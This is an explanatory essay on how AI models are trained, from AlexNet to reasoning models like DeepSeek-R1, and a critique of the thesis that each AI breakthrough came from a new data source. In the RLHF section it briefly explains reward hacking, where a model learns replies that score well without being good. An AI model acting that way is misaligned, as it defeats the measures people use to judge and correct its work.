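# Will the next AI paradigm after reasoning models come from a new data source such as video or robots?

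## How AI models are trained, from image recognition to reasoning models

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input such as a photograph or a passage of text and returns an output such as a label or the next word. The parameters start out random. Training means repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce this error, which is called the loss.

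This method, deep learning, gained wide attention in 2012, when a network named AlexNet won an image-recognition competition. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into classes. For each photograph, the network gives every class a probability, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. The loss is near zero when p is near 1 and rises as p falls, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A network that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over K classes has a loss of ln K, which is about 6.9 for the competition's 1,000 classes.

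Language models apply the same arithmetic to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 50,257 entries. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) formally describes next-token prediction as classification, with the vocabulary as the list of classes. Giving all 50,257 entries equal probability results in a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The big practical difference from ImageNet is that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. A page of a thousand tokens therefore provides about a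 thousand training examples.

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a training run takes. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule, applied to the 37 billion, gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. The International AI Safety Report estimates that the largest runs of 2025 likely passed 10^26, about thirty times as many, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

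### One algebra problem through the training stages

Take a school exercise: solve 3x + 5 = 20. The answer is x = 5.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of mostly web text. One homework page in that text contains the line "3x + 5 = 20, so 3x = 15, so x = 5". Early in training the model might give the final "5" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. Later it might give 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. Thousands of such pages use different numbers, so memorising them helps little with the next one, and the model tends to learn the subtraction and division. But pretraining teaches the model to predict likely text, which is not always true, so a forum post with a wrong solution moves the parameters towards that solution. A model fresh from pretraining may also respond to the bare exercise with a second exercise, because worksheets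 list exercises one after another.

Mid-training comes next. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for a phase of intermediate length on more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, along with some general text. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, followed by a short stage on long documents. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from start to finish took about 56 days, 47 of them for these three stages.

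In mid-training the model still predicts the next token, but the algebra problem now comes with its working written out at length, perhaps including a check that 3 × 5 + 5 equals 20. Ettinger and colleagues made some of this data synthetically. A program generated problems, existing OpenAI models wrote out their reasoning, and another program discarded the attempts with wrong answers. In a short trial run, adding synthetic reasoning data raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 18.4 to 26.8.

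In the same trial, though, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge, slipped from 55.2 to 53.7. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe the purpose of the stage as strengthening chosen abilities while keeping the foundational ones, but the Olmo experiments show that foundational abilities can weaken. A full-length run heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning scored higher than the final mixture on mathematics (60.8 against 57.3) but lower on multiple-choice questions outside science (69.6 against 77.4). Yet when Ettinger and colleagues added reasoning and instruction data to a more balanced mixture, keeping the total number of tokens the same, every group of tests improved. Within this one project, whether new data improved all skills or improved some while weakening others depended on the mixture.

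By this point the model can often solve the equation, but it doesn't reliably answer when someone asks. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains it to do so using pairs of requests and good responses. One pair might contain "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" and a reply that subtracts 5, divides by 3 and states the answer. The model learns to imitate the reply, again by predicting its tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* discusses a drawback of imitation. The answers people write tend to leave out the reflection and checking that went into them, so the model doesn't see those steps.

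In the stages that follow, the model can learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two replies to the same request, a person picks the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict such choices. Training then adjusts the first model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Suppose both replies to the algebra problem reach x = 5, but only one shows the steps. Most people would pick that one, so the model learns to show its working. Because the model is learning what people prefer, a fluent reply that ends in x = 6 can beat a clumsy correct one if the person choosing does not check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports the same objection, that human reading preferences are too subjective to be an ideal reward.

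Developers vary this stage a good deal. Ettinger and colleagues skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of better and worse responses. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 instead of human judges to assess helpfulness. The model compared each pair of replies four times, in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough winner. If training against a learned reward goes on too long, the model learns to produce replies that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement-learning stage.

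The newest stage replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is right. For the algebra problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the steps are not graded. For a programming problem, a compiler and a set of tests serve as the verifier. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics questions, from school algebra to olympiad problems, along with 17,000 competition programming problems and many multiple-choice science and logic questions. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

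How does a 1 or a 0 teach anything about algebra? In DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts each question 16 times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. Leave aside a small extra reward for correct formatting, and say 4 of the 16 attempts reach x = 5. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the token choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If correct attempts happen to be the ones in which the model substituted its answer back into the equation, substituting back becomes more common, though no one asked for it.

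If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, no attempt's score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing. Any recent model will solve 3x + 5 = 20 on all 16 attempts, so that question is no longer useful for training. The method needs questions near the limit of what the model can do, and they have to get harder as the model improves. A model that has been trained this way, and works through a problem at length before answering, is a reasoning model.

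### What a scaling law is

Developers pay for ever larger runs because the loss has fallen predictably with size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of runs, that relates the loss to the amount of data, parameters or computation. One simple form is

L = a − b ln(D)

where L is the loss, D is the amount of data, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from the runs. The logarithm makes every doubling of D worth the same reduction, b ln 2, or about 0.7b. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours of recordings helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, though the second step needs ten times as much new material.

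Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, fitted this form to a model that learned to predict people's wrist and hand movements from first-person video. Using between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video, they found L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), and the measurements lay almost exactly on the line. They give D in hours, which cannot be right, because the loss is an average squared error and the formula would make it negative above about 3,000 hours. The numbers work if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the loss falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range. Even then the formula reaches zero at about three million hours, so the loss must stop following it before that point. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond their data. *Motus2* (2026) fits the same form to a different set of recordings and gets constants of 0.101 and 0.005, so the constants from one experiment cannot be assumed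 to apply to another.

Researchers mostly use a power law with a floor for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook version, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is computation, data or model size, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became. For text, L∞ is always above zero because nobody can predict every next word. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) notes that a power law without a floor, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, is an approximation that holds only when the loss is far above the floor. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, but they expected it to flatten eventually.

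Scaling laws are good at forecasting the loss of a somewhat larger run that uses the same method and kind of data, but much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Some abilities appear suddenly, some get worse with scale, and some get worse and then recover. According to research reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss is a fair guide to ability only when the pretraining data stays the same, which it doesn't when a new data source is added. A smooth curve for hand movements shows that more recordings improve the prediction of hand movements, but not whether they would also make a model better at algebra.

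### What changed with o1 and R1

Before autumn 2024, training usually ended with instruction tuning and RLHF. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. The accuracy of o1 rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and also with the computation spent thinking about each question. Developers could now use more computation to improve results in two ways besides pretraining. However, people did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks. OpenAI gave few details of the method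 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

DeepSeek published its R1 model and the recipe for training it in January 2025. The most informative part of the release was a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning against verifiers, with no instruction tuning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, although the training did not reward length, and it began rechecking its own work. In one much-quoted attempt at an equation with nested square roots, the model writes "Wait, wait" partway through its algebra and starts re-evaluating the steps.

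Pretraining also contributed to these results. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits exposure to this text for the base model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then sort. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in one answer and did poorly at writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined verifiers with preference models. These additions made the replies more appealing but had little effect on mathematical skill, most of which had come from training with verifiers. On AlpacaEval, an automated test of how well people would like a chatbot's replies, the score rose from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1. The AIME score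 rose only from 77.9 to 79.8, and the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 75.8 to 71.5.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, says the method requires hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation. For tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing, the team had to rely on human examples and short training. Other laboratories quickly took up the approach, and one researcher calls R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

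As of December 2026, the leading models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Reinforcement learning against verifiers has been the newest stage of training for two years. In an April 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, the researcher Jack Morris proposed that the next stage will begin with a source of data that no one has yet used at scale.

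## The argument that every leap came from a new data source

Morris published the essay on 9 April 2025, while a doctoral student at Cornell. Most people, Morris writes, put the steady improvement of AI down to a steady supply of research ideas. Morris grants that ideas have made models much cheaper to train and run, but gives the few big leaps a different cause. The argument in the Freethink reprint comes down to four premises:

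1. Language models reached their present state through four breakthroughs: deep neural networks (2012), the transformer and the first language models built on it (2017 and 2018), RLHF (2022) and reasoning (2024).
2. The methods behind them were decades old.
3. Each breakthrough was the first use at scale of a new source of data: ImageNet, then the text of the web, then human ratings, then verifiers.
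4. A given dataset can teach a model only so much, whatever the architecture.

Morris concludes that the next paradigm shift will come from a source of data that the field has not yet accessed or has not "properly harnessed", rather than from "an improvement to RL or a fancy new type of neural net". The candidates are video, which Morris thinks is far more plentiful than text, and robots, which would gather data through cameras and sensors as they act.

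The second premise fits the learning rules better than the architectures. The −ln p loss goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, and the policy-gradient methods behind today's reinforcement learning go back to 1992. But Google introduced the transformer only in 2017. This network design lets each token draw directly on the tokens around it. Morris argues that without transformers, the field would have found some other design that could absorb the web, perhaps the older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. So for the transformer, the argument depends on the fourth premise.

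The fourth premise is easy to accept in a simple case. *On AI Scaling* imagines a model trained on the moves of chess players with a rating of 2,000. If it learns only to predict those moves, a better network will just predict them more accurately. For language, Morris offers one example, in which researchers spent about a year trying hundreds of variations on a non-transformer design and ended up with a model about as good as the transformer trained on the same data. Morris takes the tie as a hint of an upper bound. But the models would also have tied if the team had tuned its design until it matched the transformer and then stopped.

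Morris hedges a good deal, writing that the four breakthroughs sum up the history of AI "if you squint just a little" and that the next one may come from YouTube, robots "or something else". In an interview that July, Latent Space's *Information Theory for Language Models* (2025), Morris admitted to playing devil's advocate but also to believing the thesis. Morris conceded that recurrent networks gain less from scale than transformers do, called reasoning models "a little different" from the other cases, and declined to guess what would come after them. By September, according to a summary of Odd Lots' *Jack Morris on Finding the Next Big AI Breakthrough* (2025), Morris expected the next advances to come from private data such as users' conversations, which would mostly be more text.

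The essay also predicted that in 2025 and 2026 researchers would compete to "find, categorize, and verify everything that might be verified". This is broadly what happened, except that developers have had to build most reinforcement-learning tasks from scratch, whereas web text already existed, as SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains.

### Two forerunners

About ten years earlier, the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a similar case using dates. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short essay for Edge, he measured how long each of six celebrated advances came after its key algorithm and after its key dataset.

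| Advance | Key dataset | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue wins at chess, 1997 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 8.6 million reference documents and books | 20 | 1 |
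| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | ImageNet | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | Over fifty Atari games | 23 | 2 |

In Wissner-Gross's examples, breakthroughs came on average about eighteen years after the algorithm was proposed, but under three years after the dataset became available. This is what we would expect if good algorithms didn't lead to breakthroughs until someone assembled the right data. Wissner-Gross presents this as a hypothesis, and suggests that deliberate work on datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

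Each algorithm is dated from its earliest ancestor, though, while a dataset can be dated from its latest version. GoogLeNet used a variant of a network from 25 years before, and counting from the variant would bring that lag close to zero. Watson's documents count as one year old because of an update in 2010, although Wikipedia, one of their sources, dates from 2001. Consistent dating would shrink the gap between the two lags, perhaps by a lot. All six cases are also successes, so they provide no evidence about datasets that led nowhere.

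James Betker draws a stronger conclusion in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023), arguing that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves and that everything else is a means of delivering computation efficiently. After almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker reports that models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up behaving the same way. For example, Betker says that two quite different designs of image generator produce the same images.

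Betker's claim is one practitioner's observation, without measurements, and it holds only for models with enough parameters and training time. Both are limited, so a more efficient design can determine whether a developer reaches that point at all. The host of Latent Space made a similar objection to Morris, that an improvement in data efficiency is worth as much as a lot more data. Betker's claim is also about models that imitate their training data. Reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model for right answers, whether or not they resemble anything in a dataset, so it is unclear what such a model would converge to.

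Morris's thesis is narrower than Wissner-Gross's or Betker's because it requires a new kind of source. A bigger collection of photographs would count as a new dataset for them, but it would not meet his requirement.

### What counts as a new data source

ImageNet, the web, human ratings and compilers can all be seen as sources outside the model that determine whether its output was right. In a fixed corpus, the right answer exists before training starts and stays the same whatever the model does, as with the label on a photograph or the next word on a web page. With human judgement, the model writes something and a person decides how good it is. The remaining possibility is feedback on the model's own attempts from something other than a person, such as a compiler, a proof checker, the rules of a game, or the physical world when a robot drops a cup.

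A data source here means anything outside the model that determines which outputs are correct. It is new if no leading developer has trained on it at scale. More data from a source already in use does not count, nor does a better algorithm for learning from that source.

These data sources aren't entirely distinct. DeepSeek's mathematics verifier relies on stored answers, which are themselves a small fixed corpus. In a July follow-up, *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (2025), Morris argues that checking such an answer is essentially the same as checking a prediction of the next token.

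However, verdicts provide far less outside information than web text. Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, with a one-in-four chance of success each time. Each verdict carries about 0.81 bits of information, the entropy of a one-in-four event, so all 16 provide about 13 bits. For web text, *On AI Scaling* puts the floor on the loss at 1.82 bits per token and speculates that only the loss above the floor is information to learn from. If so, a thousand-token page would offer over 1,000 bits to a model with a loss of 3 bits per token.

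This makes verifiers an odd member of Morris's list. Morris counted them as the fourth great source of data in April, but wrote in July that they provide "limited new signal" and mainly draw out abilities that models already have. Morris also pointed to an experiment in which training on thousands of attempts at a single problem produced nearly the same reasoning performance as ordinary training. Morris now held that web-scale text is the only data that has really worked, and that the cycle of finding a paradigm, finding the data and scaling it up had happened "exactly once", with pretraining.

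### Four hard cases

DeepMind's work on the board game Go tests the definition well, because one team tried several combinations of sources. The first AlphaGo learned from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the aim for its successor as superhuman performance with no human input. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules. For each move it searched ahead with 1,600 simulations. The network then trained to predict the moves that the search favoured and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next round of searches stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

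AlphaGo Zero fits Morris's argument only in part. Its data source was the rules of Go, which settle who won, and the choice of source mattered. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Yet the source was not new, because the first AlphaGo had already learned from the results of its own games. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and became stronger through a better way of using the results of its own. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, Silver concluded, contrary to Morris, that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume.

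One experiment in the project is also relevant to the fourth premise. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Two design changes each added about 600 Elo points, a lead that gives a player about a 97% chance of winning. The experiment covered only one game, and DeepMind combined the networks with search, but in this case the architecture clearly affected how well a program played after training on the same games.

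Text written by other models is harder to classify. When the Olmo team had OpenAI's models write out worked solutions, the text was new to the Olmo model. Whether it was new to the field is another matter. According to a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, if a procedure computes Z from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Let X be the world, Y the text of the web, and Z the text that a model writes after training on the web and nothing else. Then Z contains nothing about the world that the web lacked.

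Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this kind of reasoning misses what real learners get from data, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that also learned from self-play. Its rules and its algorithm are both simple to describe, yet training produces a large network with superhuman skill. To measure what a limited learner can pick up, they consider every model that runs within a fixed computing budget and take the one that minimises

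|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average length of the data when compressed using the model. At the minimum, |P| is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The second term measures what still looks random. A photograph with its pixels shuffled has a lot of randomness and almost no structure. Pseudorandom numbers come from a short program, but *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) points out that a learner limited to feasible computation cannot tell them from real noise.

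So developers can use computation to get more training value from an old data source instead of adding a new one. Worked solutions from another model are mostly old material in a form that is easier to learn from. In the Olmo recipe, the new outside information came from a verifier, the program that discarded wrong answers. The method may not supply unlimited material, however. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau and even to decline. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes experiments in which one model wrote tasks for another to solve. As the solving model got bigger, the amount it could learn from the tasks rose and then fell.

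If what a model can learn from a dataset depends on the computing power available to it, the limit in the fourth premise rises as computers improve. Morris is familiar with this idea, and told Latent Space about measuring "usable information under computational constraints". The same research found that GPT-style models can memorise roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. If that held for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, the model could store about a sixth of a bit for each token in its pretraining data. Morris accepts that models have not yet learned everything they could from the web.

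The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 enlarged a data source already in use. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on millions of web pages. GPT-3 (2020) trained on 300 billion tokens, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives the mixture as 60% from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 21% from other internet text, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. Morris leaves GPT-3 off the list of breakthroughs, which is reasonable if a paradigm is a way of training, since GPT-3 learned by next-token prediction, as GPT-2 had.

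But large gains in ability can evidently come from scale without any new data source. Morris says in the interview that a model with 100 million parameters, asked who was president in 1990, will answer George Washington, while one with 8 billion can name every president. The thesis therefore covers only the gains that people choose to call paradigm shifts.

The last case comes from Morris himself, whose July follow-up proposes training models to reason about ordinary web text, with a reward for predicting what comes next. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) similarly has the model reason before predicting the next segment of a text, and bases the reward on the prediction's accuracy. The text itself provides the correct answer, so this is a new method applied to an old data source. If it led to the next leap, it would be just the sort of "improvement to RL" that Morris ruled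 out in his April essay. He could reply that developers had not properly harnessed the web before, but that exception would make his thesis compatible with almost any outcome.

### A thesis that is either too easy or already false

One way to defend the thesis against the hard cases is to count every training signal as data. All training responds to some signal, so any advance in training can then pass for an advance in data. In *Fracking for Data and The Copy Problem*, Elian McCarron, who is building a company that deals in data rights, counts games as an infinite source of data and says DeepMind's Atari player looked like a smarter algorithm but "was actually more data". Wissner-Gross had already listed the Atari games among datasets. By this standard AlphaGo Zero is also an advance in data, although its designers added no data source and removed one. *From AGI to ASI* treats simulation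 and learning by interaction as ways of acquiring data that grow with computing power. That usage is reasonable, but it makes data one of the things that computing power produces, so the two are no longer rival explanations.

Now suppose that only recordings count as a data source. ImageNet and the web qualify, and so do human ratings, because developers can store them as pairs of better and worse replies and train on those directly. Reasoning models, the only one of the four breakthroughs that happened in the past few years, would be a counterexample. R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning stage used no recorded examples of reasoning, only a comparatively tiny set of final answers.

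Defining a source as whatever outside the model determines what is correct avoids both problems. Reasoning models then fit the thesis, and a leap from a new algorithm on an old source would still refute it. But method becomes part of the explanation again, because compilers and answer keys existed long before 2024. According to the RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, multiple sources suggest that this kind of training became workable only with the models of about 2024 onwards, because a model has to be capable enough before it can learn in this way. The blogger Beren, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), gives data most of the credit for recent progress. Yet Beren names the switch to verifier-based reinforcement learning as the primary truly algorithmic improvement, while adding that it depends vitally on datasets. Morris lists the same switch as a new source of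 data. In the July interview, Morris describes each shift as a new technique trained on new data, which is more plausible than the essay's title and gives less reason to stop looking for techniques.

### Necessary, sufficient or a good bet

The thesis also has stronger and weaker versions. In one version, a new data source is necessary for a leap. In another, it is sufficient, so training at scale on any rich new source produces a leap. In the weakest version, a new source is only the best predictor of a leap, better than a clever paper or a bigger computer, though some leaps happen without a new source and some new sources don't lead to a leap.

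Wissner-Gross's lags support only the weakest of these claims, the one about prediction. Betker comes closest to claiming sufficiency, at least for how a model behaves, by arguing that the dataset determines everything else once there is enough computation. Morris's argument depends on necessity, because saying that the next shift will not come from better reinforcement learning or a new kind of network implies that no method will be enough without a new source.

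Four cases cannot establish that the next leap will also come from a new data source. When all four past cases fit a pattern, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives a probability of 5/6 that the next one will too. Even that is generous, because the rule assumes that nobody chose the cases to fit the pattern. The fourth premise is meant to fill this gap by explaining why better methods eventually stop producing gains. That explanation requires a ceiling on performance that better algorithms and more computation cannot raise, and the field must be close to reaching it.

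Even if every leap required a new data source, that would not favour video or robots over any other untapped source. To favour them, Morris would need to show that a new source is close to sufficient for a leap, and a list of only successes cannot show that. The essay's closing advice, that researchers should perhaps look for new data instead of new ideas, requires much less, because it is sensible as long as new sources are the best bet.

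None of the three versions of the argument establishes how broad a leap would be, and the breakthroughs on Morris's list varied in breadth. According to the essay, ImageNet drove fifteen years of progress in computer vision. Morris writes in July that pretraining on web text made models more intelligent "in just about every domain". Video could be the next great data source and still, like ImageNet, mainly advance one field.

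## What the history of AI shows about data, ideas and computing power

Most of Morris's four breakthroughs did not happen in the order we would expect if a shortage of data had held AI back before each one. In that case, a working method and enough computing power would have existed before the data became available.

### Which ingredient arrived last

ImageNet came out in 2009, three years before AlexNet. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a design from 1989 that slides the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. Its makers trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards of a type that went on sale in late 2010. They also relied on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise the photographs. Their own laboratory had published dropout only a few months earlier. So the data and the hardware became available fairly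 close together, and a new idea, though a small one, came last. Hazy Research's *What Data-Centric AI is Not*, written by data specialists, also attributes the revival of deep learning to changes in both hardware and the scale of available data.

Web text was available for much longer before the ideas and computing power to exploit it existed. The corpus that Edge lists for Google's 2005 translation system was six times as large as the one GPT-3 trained on fifteen years later. The transformer arrived in 2017, and the computing power for GPT-3 came later still. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations. AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed some 3,000 years at full speed to do this.

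The two language models that Morris names as the breakthrough barely used the open web, either. In 2018, OpenAI trained the original GPT on a collection of self-published books, and Google trained BERT on those books plus Wikipedia. OpenAI began training on web pages in bulk with GPT-2 in 2019, after the new architecture had worked well on a smaller and more ordinary corpus.

Morris dates RLHF to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022, with the caveat "to my knowledge". The method is at least five years older. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. They trained a reward model on the choices, and about 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019 and to summarising text in 2020, before using it on GPT-3 for InstructGPT. The data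 did come last in this case, but people rate a model's own replies, so they could hardly have produced the ratings before a model gave replies worth rating.

Verifiers are the oldest ingredient of reasoning models. Compilers date from the 1950s, and GSM8K and MATH, the two standard collections of mathematics problems with answers, date from 2021. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to two projects of 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. STaR, a simpler related method from 2022, fine-tuned a model on its own attempts that reached the right answer. The missing ingredient was probably a base model good enough to get hard questions right some of the time. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes it as unlikely that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2.

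| Breakthrough | Data | Method | Computing power | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet, 2009 | Convolutional network, 1989; dropout, 2012 | Suitable graphics cards, about 2010 | A refinement of the method |
| Transformer language models, 2018–2020 | Over a trillion tokens of web text by 2005 | Transformer, 2017 | About 2018 for BERT, 2020 for GPT-3 | Method, then computing power |
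| RLHF, 2022 | Ratings of GPT-3's replies, 2021–2022 | Learning from human preferences, 2017 | Enough to train GPT-3, 2020 | Data |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Compilers, 1950s; mathematics sets, 2021 | Policy gradients, 1992; current recipe, 2024 | Capable base models, about 2024 | Base model and recipe |

Several entries are arguable. Whether there was "enough computing power" depends on how much people were willing to spend, and someone who considers dropout a detail could call AlexNet a tie between data and hardware. Even so, it is hard to argue that data arrived last in more than two of the four cases. The premise that the methods were decades old also has a large exception, since the transformer was only about a year old when BERT and GPT used it.

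### How much the architecture matters

Morris's example of rival designs performing equally well on the same data is probably from *Pretraining Without Attention* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues replaced attention, the transformer's way of weighting other tokens by their content, with a state-space model, whose fixed weights depend only on the distance between tokens. They trained each design at about 350 million parameters on the same text and tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

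Wang and colleagues' best design tied with BERT, at 83.3 after a short training run and 84.8 after a medium one, but it also had multiplicative gates, which let one stream of information scale another up or down. When they put the state-space model into the ordinary transformer layout without gates, it scored 77.2 and 79.8. Even after the medium run, which was more than two and a half times as long as the short one, the ungated version scored lower than BERT had after the short run. The gated and ungated versions had similar pretraining loss, meaning they predicted the text about equally well, yet they ended up around six points apart on the tasks. The gated model and BERT also had different strengths despite their tied overall scores. After the short run, the gated model scored higher than BERT at judging whether sentences are grammatical (63.2 to 58.6) but lower on a test of whether one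 sentence follows from another (73.8 to 76.8).

The prediction task also matters. *BERT* (2018) compares two versions of a model trained on the same data, one predicting hidden words from the text on both sides and the other predicting each word from the text to its left. The left-to-right version did worse on every task, with large drops in recognising paraphrases and in answering questions about a passage.

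These are tests at one or two sizes, and the advantage of a good architecture may grow with size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training transformers against LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. Suppose that the part of the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as A₁C^(−α₁), where C is computation, and the transformer's as A₂C^(−α₂). The transformer can then match an LSTM that used C operations while using only C/f, where

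f = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) · C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the saving is a fixed multiple, but if the transformer's exponent is larger, the saving grows with the budget. Gundlach and colleagues found that it grew, with the transformer 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same results to give a 6.3-fold saving at 10^15 operations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the saving by about 2.6.

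Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, the budget of a notable model in 2023, suggests that switching from LSTMs to early transformers was equivalent to having 352 times as much computing power. Such budgets have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so on these figures a field that had stayed with LSTMs would have been about four years behind. The delay might be longer, because an LSTM reads tokens one after another, which makes it hard to spread the work over many chips, and a count of operations ignores this. It might also be much shorter. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the measured range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years tuning transformers at scale and very little time on LSTMs.

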